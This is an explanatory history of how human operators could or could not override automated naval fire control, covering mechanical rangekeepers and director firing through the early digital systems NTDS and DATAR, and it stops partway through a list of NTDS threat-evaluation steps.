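# Human operators in automated naval fire control, and when they could override the machine

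## The steps of a naval engagement and the places a person can occupy in it

Naval fire control is the measuring, calculating and pointing needed to hit a moving target from a moving ship. The target keeps moving while the shell or missile is in flight, so the crew has to aim at where it will be. From the early twentieth century, navies built machines to calculate that position, starting with mechanical computers for guns. In 1961 the US Navy began sea trials of a digital system, the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), which combined sensor reports and recommended weapons. Over the decades, navies automated more of the decisions that officers had once made alone, including which target was most dangerous and when to fire.

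People remained part of automated naval fire control throughout. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy textbook, counts "personnel, methods, communications, and organization" as part of fire control along with the equipment. Some of these people passed on numbers, and others decided whether a weapon left the ship. To override the machine means to change or stop what it would otherwise do. Whether each person could do this in the time they had depends on what happens in an engagement and in what order.

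### One engagement in order

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a course text on weapons systems for US Navy and Marine Corps officers, teaches the sequence through an invented attack. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, from the Navy's training manual for fire control technicians, uses nearly the same story but renames the enemy. A guided missile cruiser is with its battle group about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast. It is two in the morning, and the group commander has set the warning status to yellow, meaning that hostilities are probable. The student plays the Tactical Action Officer (TAO), who is responsible for the ship's weapons in the captain's absence. The TAO stands watch in the combat information center (CIC), the compartment where the crew combines the ship's sensor reports and directs its engagements.

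*Detect.* The cruiser's receiver first detects another radar's signal from the direction of the coast. It compares the signal with a stored library of radar types and displays a line of bearing, which gives a direction but no distance. Moments later the ship's long-range search radar picks up a faint return at the limit of its range. The two reports together fix the contact's position.

*Track.* Aiming requires more than a single position, so the system keeps a track, which is a running record of one detected object's position, course, speed, height and presumed identity. Each new radar measurement updates the record. The later steps all work from the track, so a mistake in it carries into each of them unless somebody catches it.

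*Identify.* In the training story, the signal matches the radar of an enemy attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. Real crews also have identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. The ship transmits a challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code that can give its type, unit, mission and altitude. A good reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A *Division Officer Training* sheet on air warfare tells junior officers that an aircraft that does not answer may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a faulty transponder. The officer in the training story does not face this problem, because nobody sends an IFF challenge and the aircraft is what its radar signal suggested.

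*Rank the threat.* With several tracks on the screen, the crew must decide which to deal with first. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) reviews how computers help with this, mainly in ground-based air defence, and identifies two usual criteria, capability and intent. Capability is the harm a target could do, judged from factors such as its weapons, the size of its formation and its distance. Intent is its determination to do that harm. Crews and programs estimate intent from the target's speed, heading and height relative to the defended ship, its use of a fire control radar, and its attempts to avoid detection.

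Intent is harder to assess than capability, which is fairly straightforward. Roux and van Vuuren report three reasons why programs struggle with intent: the evidence may be spread over a wide area and a long time, it comes in very different kinds, and it concerns human purposes, which are hard to model. They also define a threat as an aircraft that another system has already classed as hostile, near hostile or unknown, so a ranking based on this definition relies on that identification without checking it. In the training story, the aircraft's radar stops searching and locks on to a single target. From this observation alone, the TAO concludes under the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a crew may use force) that the aircraft has shown hostile intent.

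*Assign a weapon.* The simplest method takes the most dangerous threat first, gives it the best available weapon, and moves down the list. The alternative matches all the weapons to all the threats at once for the best overall result. The two methods can lead to very different assignments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile launcher stops threat A 90% of the time and threat B 80%, while a gun stops A 80% of the time and B 10%. The first method gives the launcher to A and the gun to B, and if the two outcomes are independent, the ship stops both threats 9% of the time. The second method swaps the weapons, which raises that to 64%.

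The better answer looks wrong to an officer who checks only threat A, because A no longer gets the weapon most likely to stop it. To judge the recommendation properly, the officer would have to work through the whole problem. Roux and van Vuuren note that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. An officer with a few seconds can spot an absurd pairing but would struggle to tell whether a pairing is the best one available.

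*Fire.* As the aircraft comes within range, the computer uses the aircraft's course and speed to predict an intercept point. After hearing that the weapon system has locked on, the tactical action officer authorizes "batteries released". On many consoles, an operator then takes the last physical step, using a firing key to release the weapon. After launch, the ship keeps tracking both the aircraft and the missile, and sends the missile guidance commands.

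*Assess the result.* In the story, the radar follows the target down into the sea and its signal stops. If the missile had missed, the crew could have fired another. The assessment must reach the people directing the fight, and during the Second World War sailors relayed it. The United States Fleet's *CIC Manual* required weapon stations with direct communications to report which targets they had fired on, and when they shifted targets or damaged or destroyed one.

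Sources divide the sequence differently. The course text lists six functions, while *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for the contents of combat-system manuals, groups the work under four headings. The sequence is also commonly called the kill chain. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) explains that it is called a chain because the decisions and actions are linked, and an interruption at any stage can break the process. In principle, then, a person at any link can stop the engagement, but this is easier at some links than at others. Correcting a false identity early may take one console entry, whereas after launch the correction helps only if the crew can still divert or destroy the missile.

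### Who sits in the combat information center

Sailors usually call the CIC "Combat". *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* defines the CIC's mission as keeping the ship's command and control stations informed of the tactical situation at all times. A *Division Officer Training* sheet on the CIC divides the work into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and sending out information. Evaluation ends in a decision that the CIC may pass to the ship's command as a recommendation.

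The TAO heads the watch. The captain appoints TAOs in writing and usually gives them authority to release weapons. Much of the TAO's information comes through other watchstanders. On a ship with NTDS or one of its successors, detector-trackers follow the air and surface contacts, and an identification operator works to identify them. A tracking supervisor oversees these watchstanders and is responsible for the accuracy of the contact information. Electronic warfare operators report the radar signals they intercept, and an air intercept controller talks to the ship's assigned fighters. The ship's weapons coordinator links the TAO to the weapons, passing engagement and firing orders to the gun and missile teams by voice or through the computer.

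This arrangement is meant to spare the TAO too much detail; the training sheet describes processing as the elimination of non-essential data. But it also means that the TAO, who has authority to fire, may be among the people furthest from the raw evidence. An identification operator may know that a label was a guess, but the TAO sees only the label unless somebody reports the doubt.

Wartime CICs were organized similarly but involved far more talking. An officer called the evaluator held the central position, and the United States Fleet manual called for a CIC officer qualified to take over from him. Sailors known as "talkers" worked the telephone circuits. The CIC had plots and displays of the whole situation, but according to the manual, control stations elsewhere in the ship still depended largely on spoken information.

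### Four roles for a person

Job titles vary between navies and decades, and they are a poor guide to how much influence a person has. What the person does to the machine's output is a more useful guide.

| Role | What the person does | Naval example |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying | Passes a machine's output to the next machine or person | A talker reads a target's bearing from a display and repeats it to a gun crew |
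| Confirming | Accepts or rejects a recommendation before the system acts on it | A weapons coordinator accepts the computer's pairing of a missile launcher with a track |
| Releasing | Gives the order, or works the control, that lets the weapon go | A console operator closes the firing key on the TAO's order |
| Stopping | Breaks off an action already under way | An operator orders a gun in automatic operation to cease firing |

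One person may fill several roles. The TAO in the training story judges the aircraft hostile, selects a missile and releases it within a few minutes. The roles can also be hard to tell apart in practice. *Combat Systems*, a chapter in a Navy manual for electronics technicians, describes a combat direction system, the successor to NTDS, whose program evaluates sensor data and sends out recommendations. Confirming a recommendation requires the time and means to question it, so an officer who accepts every one because there is never time to do anything else is only relaying them, even if the watch list describes the post differently.

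A talker who only relays numbers can still affect the outcome by mishearing one, passing it late, or noticing that it makes no sense and querying it. But the talker's duty is to pass the numbers on, and stopping to judge each one slows down the guns.

### Consent and exception

In management by consent, the machine acts only if a person approves. In management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it, so the weapon fires if the operator does nothing.

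An operator's response may be missing because the operator deliberately withheld it, was busy with another track, did not understand the display, or was talking into a dead telephone circuit. Under consent, where the weapon fires only if the operator approves, a missing response protects whatever is in front of the weapon, including a friendly aircraft, but leaves the ship exposed if the threat is real. Under exception, where the weapon fires unless the operator objects, it protects the ship but endangers the friendly aircraft. Neither arrangement is safer in general, because which error is worse depends on what the weapon is aimed at, and the crew may not know that yet.

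Under exception, the operator also has limited time to intervene. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* applies the term to Patriot, a US land-based missile system whose operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution. Under consent, approval can become a habit, and operators may press the button without examining what they are approving.

The two arrangements, exception and consent, are distinct from the labels on a ship's mode switches. *Command, Control, and Communication*, a later chapter of the officers' course text, distinguishes automatic, semi-automatic and manual operation of a combat direction system. The specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, applies the same three words to one step, pairing threats with weapons. A ship could therefore make that pairing automatically and still require a person to release the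 weapon, operating by exception at the first step and by consent at the second.

People also exercise control before any target appears. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes crews manually entering what the Navy calls doctrine into the combat system to adjust and select its automated reactions to threats. Someone has therefore decided in advance when the ship will respond to a type of target. This does not establish whether anyone can revise that decision once a particular aircraft appears.

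### Four tests of an override

In this report, an override is real only if the operator has information unaffected by the machine's error, enough time, a working control, and the authority and readiness to use it. A cease-fire button on a console is therefore little evidence of a real override by itself. These four tests are working criteria for comparing equipment and cases from different periods, and do not come from any navy's doctrine.

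It is easy to overestimate how much independent information an operator has. The *Division Officer Training* sheet on the combat information center lists fourteen sources available to the watch, including radar, IFF, lookouts, weather forecasts and the combat data system. But the combat data system itself draws on the ship's radars and on reports from other ships. If it has assigned the wrong identity to a track, a second screen showing that track will repeat the mistake, so two operators comparing their screens won't find it. A lookout's sighting or a pilot's reply to a radio call would provide an independent check.

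Time means the decision window, from the first usable track to the last moment a human decision can still change the outcome. This window is shorter than the whole engagement, by an amount that depends on the weapon and the target.

The control has to work at the stage the engagement has reached. A firing key can hold back a missile that is still on its launcher, but releasing the key has no effect on one in flight. The control also includes whatever connects the person to the weapon. An officer who can stop a gun only by shouting to someone at another console depends on that person hearing.

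The tracker who first sees that something is wrong may have no authority to stop the engagement, and the TAO, who has that authority, may not be ready to use it after hours of watching a system that has needed no help. The clearest statement of the readiness problem is in the *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on designing systems for human users. It holds that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and that reducing their active involvement may lead to slower responses in an emergency. Warships have drills and battle stations that air traffic centers lack, so the chapter is a reason to look for the problem at sea but does not prove that it occurs there.

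The four tests concern whether a crew has the opportunity to override the machine. A crew can pass all four and still decide wrongly, and an override can be the mistake, as when an operator stops a weapon that was about to hit a real attacker.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Manuals and specifications are the best source for what each operator was supposed to do, but they are weakest on unexpected events. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, for example, calls for manuals to describe the ship's initial response to "any normally expected threat", which would hardly include a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled hostile.

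Inquiries show what a crew did, sometimes second by second, because investigators can question the people on watch and recover the ship's data. But each inquiry covers one failure, and engagements that went well seldom get the same scrutiny, so even many inquiries together cannot show how often operators catch a machine's error.

Researchers can answer that kind of question by experiment, for the conditions they create. They can give two groups the same tracks, add a wrong recommendation for one group only, and attribute the difference in their decisions to the recommendation. But the conditions are artificial. The participants may not be naval officers, the errors may be far more frequent than at sea, and everyone knows that no missile is coming.

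## What the machines and manuals show: operators in mechanical gun fire control, 1900 to 1945

Suppose an enemy ship 15,000 yards away crosses the line of fire at 30 knots, and a shell takes 25 seconds to reach it. The ship moves about 420 yards in that time, so the gun has to point about 1.6 degrees ahead of it. If the crew thinks the ship is making only 27 knots, the shells land about 42 yards behind the point they should have hit.

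A small sideways error may not matter against a ship seen side-on, since a battleship of the period was about 200 yards long. Errors in range matter more, because the same ship was only about 30 to 35 yards wide. A 3-knot error in the target's estimated closing speed adds about 100 yards of range error each minute until someone corrects it.

A firing ship's crew cannot measure a target's course or speed directly, so they measure its range and bearing repeatedly and infer its movement from the changes. Officers at first calculated the movement on paper. Later they supervised machines that calculated it, and by 1940 the newest US computer also did most of the correcting. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), the dissertation on which Mindell based his book *Between Human and Machine* (2002), traces this change through the US Navy and the companies that supplied it.

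### Plotting by hand and by machine

Around 1900, navies expected to fight at 2,000 to 4,000 yards, and each gunner aimed his own gun. He waited for the ship's roll to carry his sights across the target and fired a little early to allow for his reaction time, which differed from man to man. In 1898 Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy changed the gearing of the handwheel so that the gunner could move the gun faster, and gave him a better telescope. The gunner could now keep the target in view through the whole roll, a method called continuous aim. He was also physically able to override an order, because he could see the ship he was about to hit and could choose not to fire if it was the wrong one.

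By the First World War, battleship guns could reach 20,000 yards, and a gunner could not judge by eye how far ahead to aim. Officers in an armored plotting room below decks did the calculation instead. British officers had two simple aids, the dumaresq and the Vickers clock. The dumaresq, a kind of mechanical slide rule, converted the courses and speeds of the two ships into a range rate, or how fast the distance between them was changing. An officer then set the Vickers clock to the present range and its hand to run at that rate. If the range was 5,000 yards and growing by 500 yards a minute, the clock would show 5,500 after one minute and 6,000 after two. If the rangefinder gave a different range, the officers knew they had the target's course or speed wrong and adjusted their estimate until the two ranges matched.

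The clock ran at a fixed speed, but the range rate hardly ever stays fixed. For example, two ships might each be moving at 30 knots on opposite, parallel courses 10,000 yards apart. When they are 18,000 yards from each other, the range is closing at nearly 1,700 yards a minute. About seven and a half minutes later they are abreast, and the range momentarily stops closing. A clock left at the first rate would be more than 400 yards out after three minutes, so someone had to keep resetting it.

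Arthur Hungerford Pollen, who managed a company that made newspaper equipment, wanted a machine to work out the range rate, which is how fast the distance to the target was changing. His Argo clock updated the range rate continuously, and his wider system plotted the data on paper automatically. Frederic Dreyer, a Royal Navy gunnery officer, left more of the work to people. On the Dreyer table, operators plotted measured ranges against time on a moving roll of paper and judged by eye which line fitted them best. The slope of the line gave the range rate. An experienced operator could disregard a wild reading and see from the scatter of the marks how far to trust the result.

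The Admiralty chose Dreyer's table in 1913, and historians still disagree about whether it was right. Jon Sumida, whose *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989) is Mindell's main source on the dispute, explains the decision partly by the interests of gunnery officers, whose standing rested on skilled judgment under fire that Pollen's machine made less necessary. Mindell also cites the Battle of Jutland in May 1916, where British and German fleets fought at 14,000 to 18,000 yards and fewer than 3 percent of British shells hit. He blames the low hit rate on the Dreyer table's difficulty with a changing range rate and points out that the one ship with Pollen's system shot best.

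John Brooks reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland* (2005). He argues that the Dreyer tables suited the conditions of action better than Pollen's equipment did, and that the British battlecruisers were lost mainly because of poor tactics and training. The evidence from Jutland alone cannot settle the matter, because one ship's good shooting might reflect its machine, its crew, the light or its target.

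The two designs relied on human judgment at different stages. On Dreyer's table, a person could reject a bad reading before it affected the range rate. With Pollen's clock, a person would more often have to notice that a finished answer was wrong. But even Pollen believed that the crew could find the range for the guns only by watching the shells fall. His machine was meant to cancel out the motion of the two ships, so that the crew could correct their fire as if both were standing still.

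American plotting rooms before the war relied on people much as Dreyer did. Officers plotted the reports on a chart, discarded readings that looked spurious, and averaged the rest by eye. Clymer writes in *The Mechanical Analog Computers of Hannibal Ford and William Newell* that senior fleet officers resisted the first American rangekeepers because a plotting board let them see the situation at a glance. Their objection was reasonable, because a dial showing a single range left out the measurements that a chart displayed as evidence for it.

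### Following the pointer

The plotting room still had to get its answer to the guns. Voice tubes and telephones were slow, and people misheard numbers. In 1905 a US Navy board asked for ranges and deflections (the sideways part of the aim) to appear on an indicator "directly in front of the eyes of the sight setter". The Sperry Gyroscope Company sold a system of this kind by 1916. It worked as follows for train, the direction in which a turret points:

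1. An officer in the plotting room reads off the required train and enters it with a hand crank.
2. An electrical signal moves an arrow on a dial inside the turret.
3. A small picture of a turret on the same dial shows where the real turret is pointing.
4. The turret's operator turns the turret until the picture lines up with the arrow.
5. A transmitter on the turret's gearing reports its actual train to the plotting room, where the officers check it before firing.

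The operator in step 4 had become part of a control loop. In Mindell's description, his only job was to follow the pointer. He compared two positions and reduced the difference to zero, and he did not need to see the target or know what it was. An electric motor with a suitable controller would later take over this task.

The arrangement made it much easier to check the crew than the order. Step 5 showed the officers whether a turret had obeyed, and Sperry advertised that its recording plotter would immediately reveal carelessness by any instrument operator. The men in the turret had no comparable view of the officers' work and would follow the arrow even if it was wrong.

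The order shown on the dial was sometimes wrong. Sperry's equipment transmitted changes of position one step at a time, and a receiver that missed some steps stayed wrong until somebody reset it. The shock of a heavy salvo usually made receivers miss steps. An operator could then match his dial exactly and still point the guns in the wrong direction. The commander of the battleship *Pennsylvania* complained that his crew had to spend considerable time checking the instruments every day at general quarters. The Navy turned to General Electric, whose transmitters and receivers realigned automatically. This fixed the fault but still left the turret crew with no independent way to judge the order.

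### One officer fires all the guns

Percy Scott, who had made individual gunners so effective, also introduced director firing, which replaced them. One officer sat high in the ship with a precision telescope and aimed for the whole battery, and the turrets followed the pointers he controlled. He waited for the ship to reach a chosen point in its roll, then pressed a button. At first the button sounded a buzzer that signaled the turrets to fire, but soon it fired the guns directly.

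A turret crew that heard a buzzer still had to act before the gun fired, so a man who thought the order mistaken could at least hesitate. Once an electrical trigger aloft replaced the buzzer, a loaded gun fired when the officer chose, and the gun crew's role changed from releasing the weapon to relaying the aim.

Navies centralized firing so that the shells of a salvo would land together. A spotter with a telescope could then see whether the group had fallen short or long and call one correction for all the guns. The ideal was a straddle, where some splashes fall short of the target and some beyond, which suggests that other shells are hitting. Splashes are much harder to read when each gun fires in its own time. Central firing gave the crew its best check on the calculation. It also took the trigger away from most of the people who had held one, although navies did not adopt it to reduce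 gunners' discretion.

Clymer reports that the British navy left control of the fire with the officers at the director, who used the plotting room mainly to correct the range. In the US Navy, the plotting room crew controlled it, so the people with the most influence over where the shells went were below decks behind armor and knew about the enemy only from instruments and other people's reports.

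In 1929 the Arma company introduced the stable element, a gyroscope that kept a level reference in the plotting room, and the firing key moved down beside it. When the gunnery officer pressed the key, the stable element delayed the firing signal until just before the ship was level, so that the shell would leave the barrel at the right instant. This was management by consent, although the machine set the moment of firing. The officer could presumably change his mind during the few seconds the ship took to roll level. The key remained in use after digital fire control changed the system behind it.

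### The Ford Rangekeeper

In 1916 Hannibal Ford delivered the US Navy's first rangekeeper, a mechanical computer that continuously predicts a target's range and bearing and the gun settings needed to hit it. Mindell, Clymer and the U.S. Naval Institute (2015) agree that people supplied most of the numbers it used, though their accounts differ on one or two details (Clymer lists the ship's own course as a hand setting).

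| Setting | Where it came from | How it entered the early rangekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Own ship's course | Gyrocompass | Automatically, with a hand setting in reserve |
| Own ship's speed | Ship's log or propeller counter | By hand |
| Target's bearing | Bearing instrument high in the ship | By hand, from a dial |
| Target's range | Rangefinder | By telephone, then by hand |
| Target's course and speed | Gunnery officer's estimate | By hand, then corrected |
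| Splash corrections | Spotter | By hand |
| Delay before firing | Allowance for sending the order, loading and elevating | By hand |

The last row shows how the calculation accounted for the time the rest of the crew took. The rangekeeper had to predict where the target would be when the shell landed, which depended on that time as well as on the shell's flight. An operator cranked in an allowance for the crew's time.

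The gunnery officer's first estimate of the target's course and speed was bound to be wrong, and Ford designed the dials to show by how much. A small ship figure on one dial turned to show the target's estimated course, and a button inside it showed the estimated speed. A wire across the dial showed the speed from the range calculation. On a compass scale, a gold pointer gave the predicted bearing and a white pointer the observed one. The operator adjusted the estimates until the wire lay over the button and the two pointers agreed. If the target later turned, the indicators drifted apart again, alerting him to the change. He could then start from the old solution, which was usually close to the new one because large ships turn slowly.

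This let the operator override the machine's answer, as Ford intended. He wrote that the attendant could "exercise a certain amount of discretion in acceptance of incoming information" and could run the device by hand if the electrical parts failed. When officers tested the rangekeeper aboard the battleship *Texas* in August 1916, it solved the problem of two ships passing at 30 knots, which they considered beyond any existing method. They also reported that its value depended considerably on the operator's skill. Mindell observes that the operators would be gunnery lieutenants like those on the board, who had some reason to welcome that finding.

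In a later trial aboard the *Louisiana*, the Navy found Ford's machine and Pollen's equally accurate. But its report of March 1919 held that any good man could run Pollen's without an officer present, while nobody should touch Ford's unless an officer was there. The crew trusted Pollen's more, though they had less practice with Ford's. So the machine that left more room for judgment was also easier for an unskilled operator to misuse. A designer probably could not have allowed for more judgment without also making misuse easier.

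The operator corrected his estimates against the same rangefinder and bearing instrument that had supplied his starting figures, so he could not detect an error in the instruments this way. If the rangefinder read 500 yards too long, the dials could agree and the shells would still miss. Only the splashes could reveal the error. A spotter reported how far from the target the shells had fallen, and an operator cranked the correction into the range or deflection.

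Correcting fire from the splashes took nearly a minute at 15,000 yards, even if the spotter and crew acted almost instantly. The first salvo was in the air for 25 seconds. The spotter then had to judge the splashes and call the correction, the crew had to set it and fire again, and the next salvo took another 25 seconds to show whether the change was right. Clymer adds that the early rangekeepers could not predict while the operator used splash reports to correct the target's course and speed. The delay was tolerable against a battleship on a steady course, because the engagement lasted many minutes and the crew could follow a missed salvo with a better one.

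By these standards, the early rangekeeper operator, with the spotter's help, had independent information and usually enough time to act on it. He also had working controls and the authority to use them, since correcting the solution was his job. But he could only change where the guns pointed, and his dials gave him no way to tell whether the target was the right one.

The design lasted into the 1940s. In 1933, according to Clymer, range and splash corrections still arrived by telephone, though the director sent the bearing automatically. On December 7, 1941, all but five American battleships still had the Ford Rangekeeper Mark I. The newer Mark 8 received most of its data automatically and kept hand inputs as backups.

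On the last battleships the check became easier. Naval Gazing (2017), a naval history blog, explains that the rangekeeper could steer the director's telescopes toward the target's calculated position. If the target slid out of the crosshairs, the solution was wrong, and by bringing the crosshairs back the crew also corrected the rangekeeper. To show how well this worked, the blog describes the battleship *Iowa* bombarding Ponape Atoll in 1944, when the ship steamed out of sight of its reference point for 15 minutes while the director followed it automatically. That reference point was a fixed point on land, whereas an enemy ship could have turned during those 15 minutes without the crew seeing the crosshairs drift off it.

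### The Mark 1 computer and the Mark 37 director

Aircraft gave crews less time. An aircraft closing at 250 knots covers 8,000 yards in under a minute, about as long as the surface crew needed to fire, observe, correct and observe again. An aircraft also moves in three dimensions, and the crew had to set a time fuze so that the shell would burst near it.

The US Navy introduced the Mark 37 gun fire control system in 1939. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* calls it the standard system for the 5-inch guns used against both ships and aircraft. A director on the ship's upper works held the sights and, later, the radar. The Mark 1 computer was below decks and, like the rangekeepers it succeeded, was built by Ford. The director crew kept their sights on the target. The computer took the director's measurements, worked out how the target was moving, and sent aiming orders to the guns.

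On the older rangekeepers, an operator compared the estimated and observed motion and adjusted one to fit the other. The Mark 1 did this automatically, converging on the answer while the operators only had to keep tracking. This saved them time and effort, but it removed the task that had required someone to look for a disagreement between the two motions.

The U.S. Navy's manual for the computer, *Computer Mark 1 and Modifications* (1945), still gives the operator work to do. It distinguishes four types of operation: automatic, semi-automatic, manual and local. ("Local" here refers to a way of running the computer, not to a turret being aimed independently.) An addendum labels automatic operation "Normal" for surface targets, which indicates that the Navy expected crews to use it most of the time against them.

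In an appendix to the manual, the U.S. Navy also warns that the computer's accuracy begins to fall very sharply when the target is more than 70 degrees above the horizon or the ship's tilt exceeds 20 degrees. Other errors were usually harmless but could grow large enough that the director and computer operators needed to allow for them. Elsewhere the Navy advises anyone who will operate the computer to study its internal workings, because most of this theory is useful to them. An operator would have to recall these limits during an air attack, but he would have some information that the machine's error did not affect, because he could see how high the target was and feel how far the ship was rolling.

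It is not certain how closely crews followed any of this. In a separate pamphlet on operating the whole Mark 37 system, the U.S. Navy offers its procedures as suggestions, says it does not intend to set doctrine, and invites readers to send in better procedures. Each ship's crew may well have worked out its own habits.

Meanwhile, motors were replacing the men who followed the pointers. Clymer writes that by about 1940, powerful automatic drives let guns of all sizes follow the computer's orders directly, so they could fire accurately at any point in the ship's roll. Some equipment still allowed the old method. According to NavSource, a naval history site, the Mark 40 director on battleships sent elevation orders to the 16-inch turrets in two forms, "automatic" and "indicating", and the "indicating" order moved a pointer for a person to match. The fire control officer still designated the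 target, and the director's trainer turned his handwheels to bring the director onto it.

The automatic equipment could also be unstable. When a motor corrects an error too strongly, it overshoots, corrects back and overshoots again, so the gun or director swings back and forth. The Mark 37's tracking had this problem, and Mindell reports that radar made it worse. The first test of a complete system, from director to gun, gave "entirely unsatisfactory" results. A human pointer-follower would have been slower, but he might have noticed that the orders were swinging and waited for them to settle.

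Clymer, a former Ford engineer, gives a generous account of the company's machines but acknowledges their shortcomings. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance judged the Mark 1 "enormously successful". Yet the Mark 37 was much less accurate at short range when the target moved quickly across the sky, and Japanese pilots exploited this weakness with dive bombers and other close attacks.

For these attacks the Navy gave aiming back to the gunner. Charles Stark Draper of MIT developed the Mark 14 gun sight, which entered service in 1942, and the Navy bought 85,000 of them. The gunner swung the sight to follow the aircraft, while gyroscopes measured how fast he was turning and offset the aim to lead the target. The sight was accurate only to about 2 percent, but it needed no plotting room. It also restored much of the control that Percy Scott's gunner had in 1898, since the man aiming could see the aircraft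 and stop shooting if he recognized it as friendly in the few seconds he had.

### Local control of a turret

Turret crews on big-gun ships could also take over from the central system. Each turret had its own rangefinder and instruments, and its crew could use them to aim and fire without the director. Whether this was a usable override depends on which of the four tests one applies.

The equipment itself was adequate. The patent *Main battery multiple gun turret sight mechanism* describes independent equipment in each turret that a crew can select in place of the primary or auxiliary fire control. The word "select" suggests that the designers did not see local control only as a last resort. Using switchboards in the plotting room, the crew could also connect the guns to another director or split the battery between two targets. A turret with its own optics had information that a fault in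 the rangekeeper could not corrupt. Gun actions between ships lasted many minutes, so the turret crew would often have had time to use that information.

A turret officer who could hear his orders but thought them mistaken would have had the means to act on his own, but no evident right to do so. The U.S. Naval Academy's textbook describes him as directing the guns "under specific orders" from the stations that control the battery. When battle damage isolates his turret, he may have wide discretion and must be prepared to run it himself. The textbook links this discretion to the loss of communication and does not mention disagreement with an order. Mindell likewise describes local fire as a backup in case the director system failed in battle.

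He would also have had good reasons to stay under central control. By leaving it, he would have lost the rangekeeper's prediction, and his splashes would have fallen among those of the other turrets and confused the spotter. If the plotting room was right, he would have made the whole ship's shooting worse. Local control would not have stopped the other turrets from firing, so it could not have saved a friendly ship that the director's crew had mistaken for an enemy.

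Local control was a fallback after damage for the turret crew, but it was closer to an override for the gunnery officer, who could order it, or a change of director, if he lost confidence in the central solution. He could also keep his hand off the firing key, which was the only one of these measures that stopped the whole battery.

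## The first digital systems, as their builders and users described them

By the end of the Second World War, radar was detecting more aircraft than a warship's crew could deal with. In October 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the wartime Chief of Naval Operations, complained to the US Navy's technical bureaus that crews could handle only a few raids (single attacking aircraft or groups flying together) at once. The Mark 1 computer could aim guns at a single target, but officers still had to choose that target from among many.

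NTDS was the US Navy's eventual answer. *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* begins a long history of the system by David L. Boslaugh, a retired Navy captain who worked on it as an assistant project officer. He draws on Navy and contractor documents and on his former colleagues' recollections, which he takes from letters and interviews, mostly from the 1990s. He knew the equipment and the people well, and he plainly admires both. His account is most convincing where it records something embarrassing to the project, and least convincing where it rests on one colleague's memory of a success.

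### Voice reports and grease pencils

In the early 1950s, a sailor at a radar screen called out the range and bearing of each aircraft. Another sailor marked the position in grease pencil on a large sheet of lit plexiglass, writing backwards so that the officers on the other side could read it. Somebody else worked out each aircraft's course and speed from successive marks. Each ship's crew watched one sector of the sky and read its tracks over voice radio to the other ships, where sailors drew them again.

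Hand plotting was slow even when nobody made a mistake. Boslaugh quotes a history of the Royal Australian Navy's combat data center, which was still describing the method in 1970. An experienced operator could call out about twelve contacts a minute. An operator covering twenty raids could therefore update each one only every 100 seconds, while an aircraft flying at 500 knots covered about 14 nautical miles.

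Two sets of exercises showed that crews could not keep up with a large attack. In 1948 the Royal Navy found that its crews could plot about 12 simultaneous raids and assign weapons to them, but that the whole organization broke down above 20, regardless of the crews' size or experience. In the US Navy's exercises of 1950, crews recorded only three quarters of the attackers and assigned guns or fighters to about 75 percent of those. Even if every assigned weapon had destroyed its target, about 44 percent of the attackers would have got through. Boslaugh takes these results from a 1991 book on missile cruisers, not from the exercise reports, so the exact figures are less certain than the general failure.

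In these exercises, the crews plotting by hand mostly failed by leaving aircraft out. The plot passed through several people, any of whom might have noticed an error in a track, but they could not correct tracks that had not been drawn.

### British and Canadian systems

Britain's Comprehensive Display System, which the Royal Navy took to sea in the late 1950s, used analog electronics to store tracks and show them on shared displays. Operators had to find each aircraft on a radar screen and enter it by hand. The system's digital successor, Action Data Automation, took over some of that work. According to Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System*, one of its computers was used only to detect and track targets automatically.

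The Royal Canadian Navy started from a different problem, protecting convoys from submarines. IEEE-USA InSight, an engineering association's magazine, describes the navy's Digital Automated Tracking and Resolving system (DATAR), drawing on the work of the historian John Vardalas. In 1953 the Canadians tested DATAR on two minesweepers, with a shore station simulating the submarines. An operator rolled a trackball, which the DATAR team had invented, to move a cursor over a target. The screen then showed the target's speed, direction, range and bearing, and a digital radio link gave both ships the same picture.

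DATAR could handle 64 targets in an area 80 miles square. Boslaugh and IEEE-USA InSight both describe a system that supplied a shared picture and left people to decide what to attack. Each computer contained 3,800 vacuum tubes, and during the trials engineers worked below decks to replace the ones that failed. Canada could not afford to develop the system alone and the US Navy did not buy it, but DATAR's leading engineer later advised the NTDS project.

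### From McNally's concept to a ranked list

In early 1955 Commander Irvin McNally, a US Navy radar specialist, wrote a 15-page proposal for a system built around transistorized computers. He and Commander Edward Svendsen, who had been building secret codebreaking computers, then expanded it into a full set of requirements. McNally wanted each ship to follow 1,000 tracks at once, a figure the Navy later cut to 250. He also wanted a computer in every larger warship, because a fleet that relied on one command ship would be blind if it lost that ship.

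According to Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, the two men intended the computer to take over the plotting teams' repetitive work, rank the attackers and recommend a weapon, but not to replace human judgment or pull the firing key. IEEE-USA InSight goes further and says the computer would "assign" the response. But its account of NTDS comes from Boslaugh's research, so the difference is probably loose wording rather than evidence of another plan. For the same reason, the article does not independently confirm his account.

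The ranking and the recommendation came from a program for threat evaluation and weapon assignment, which became the largest in the system. Boslaugh, in *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, sets out what it had to do:

1. For each hostile or unidentified track, calculate how close the aircraft would come to the defended area and when.
2. Combine this with the aircraft's speed, height and heading relative to the area, the size of the raid, any known weapons, and whether the crew had confirmed it as hostile.
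3. Rank the tracks and show the most threatening ones to the ship's weapons coordinator.
4. Check which ships and fighters had a weapon that could reach the target before it released its own.
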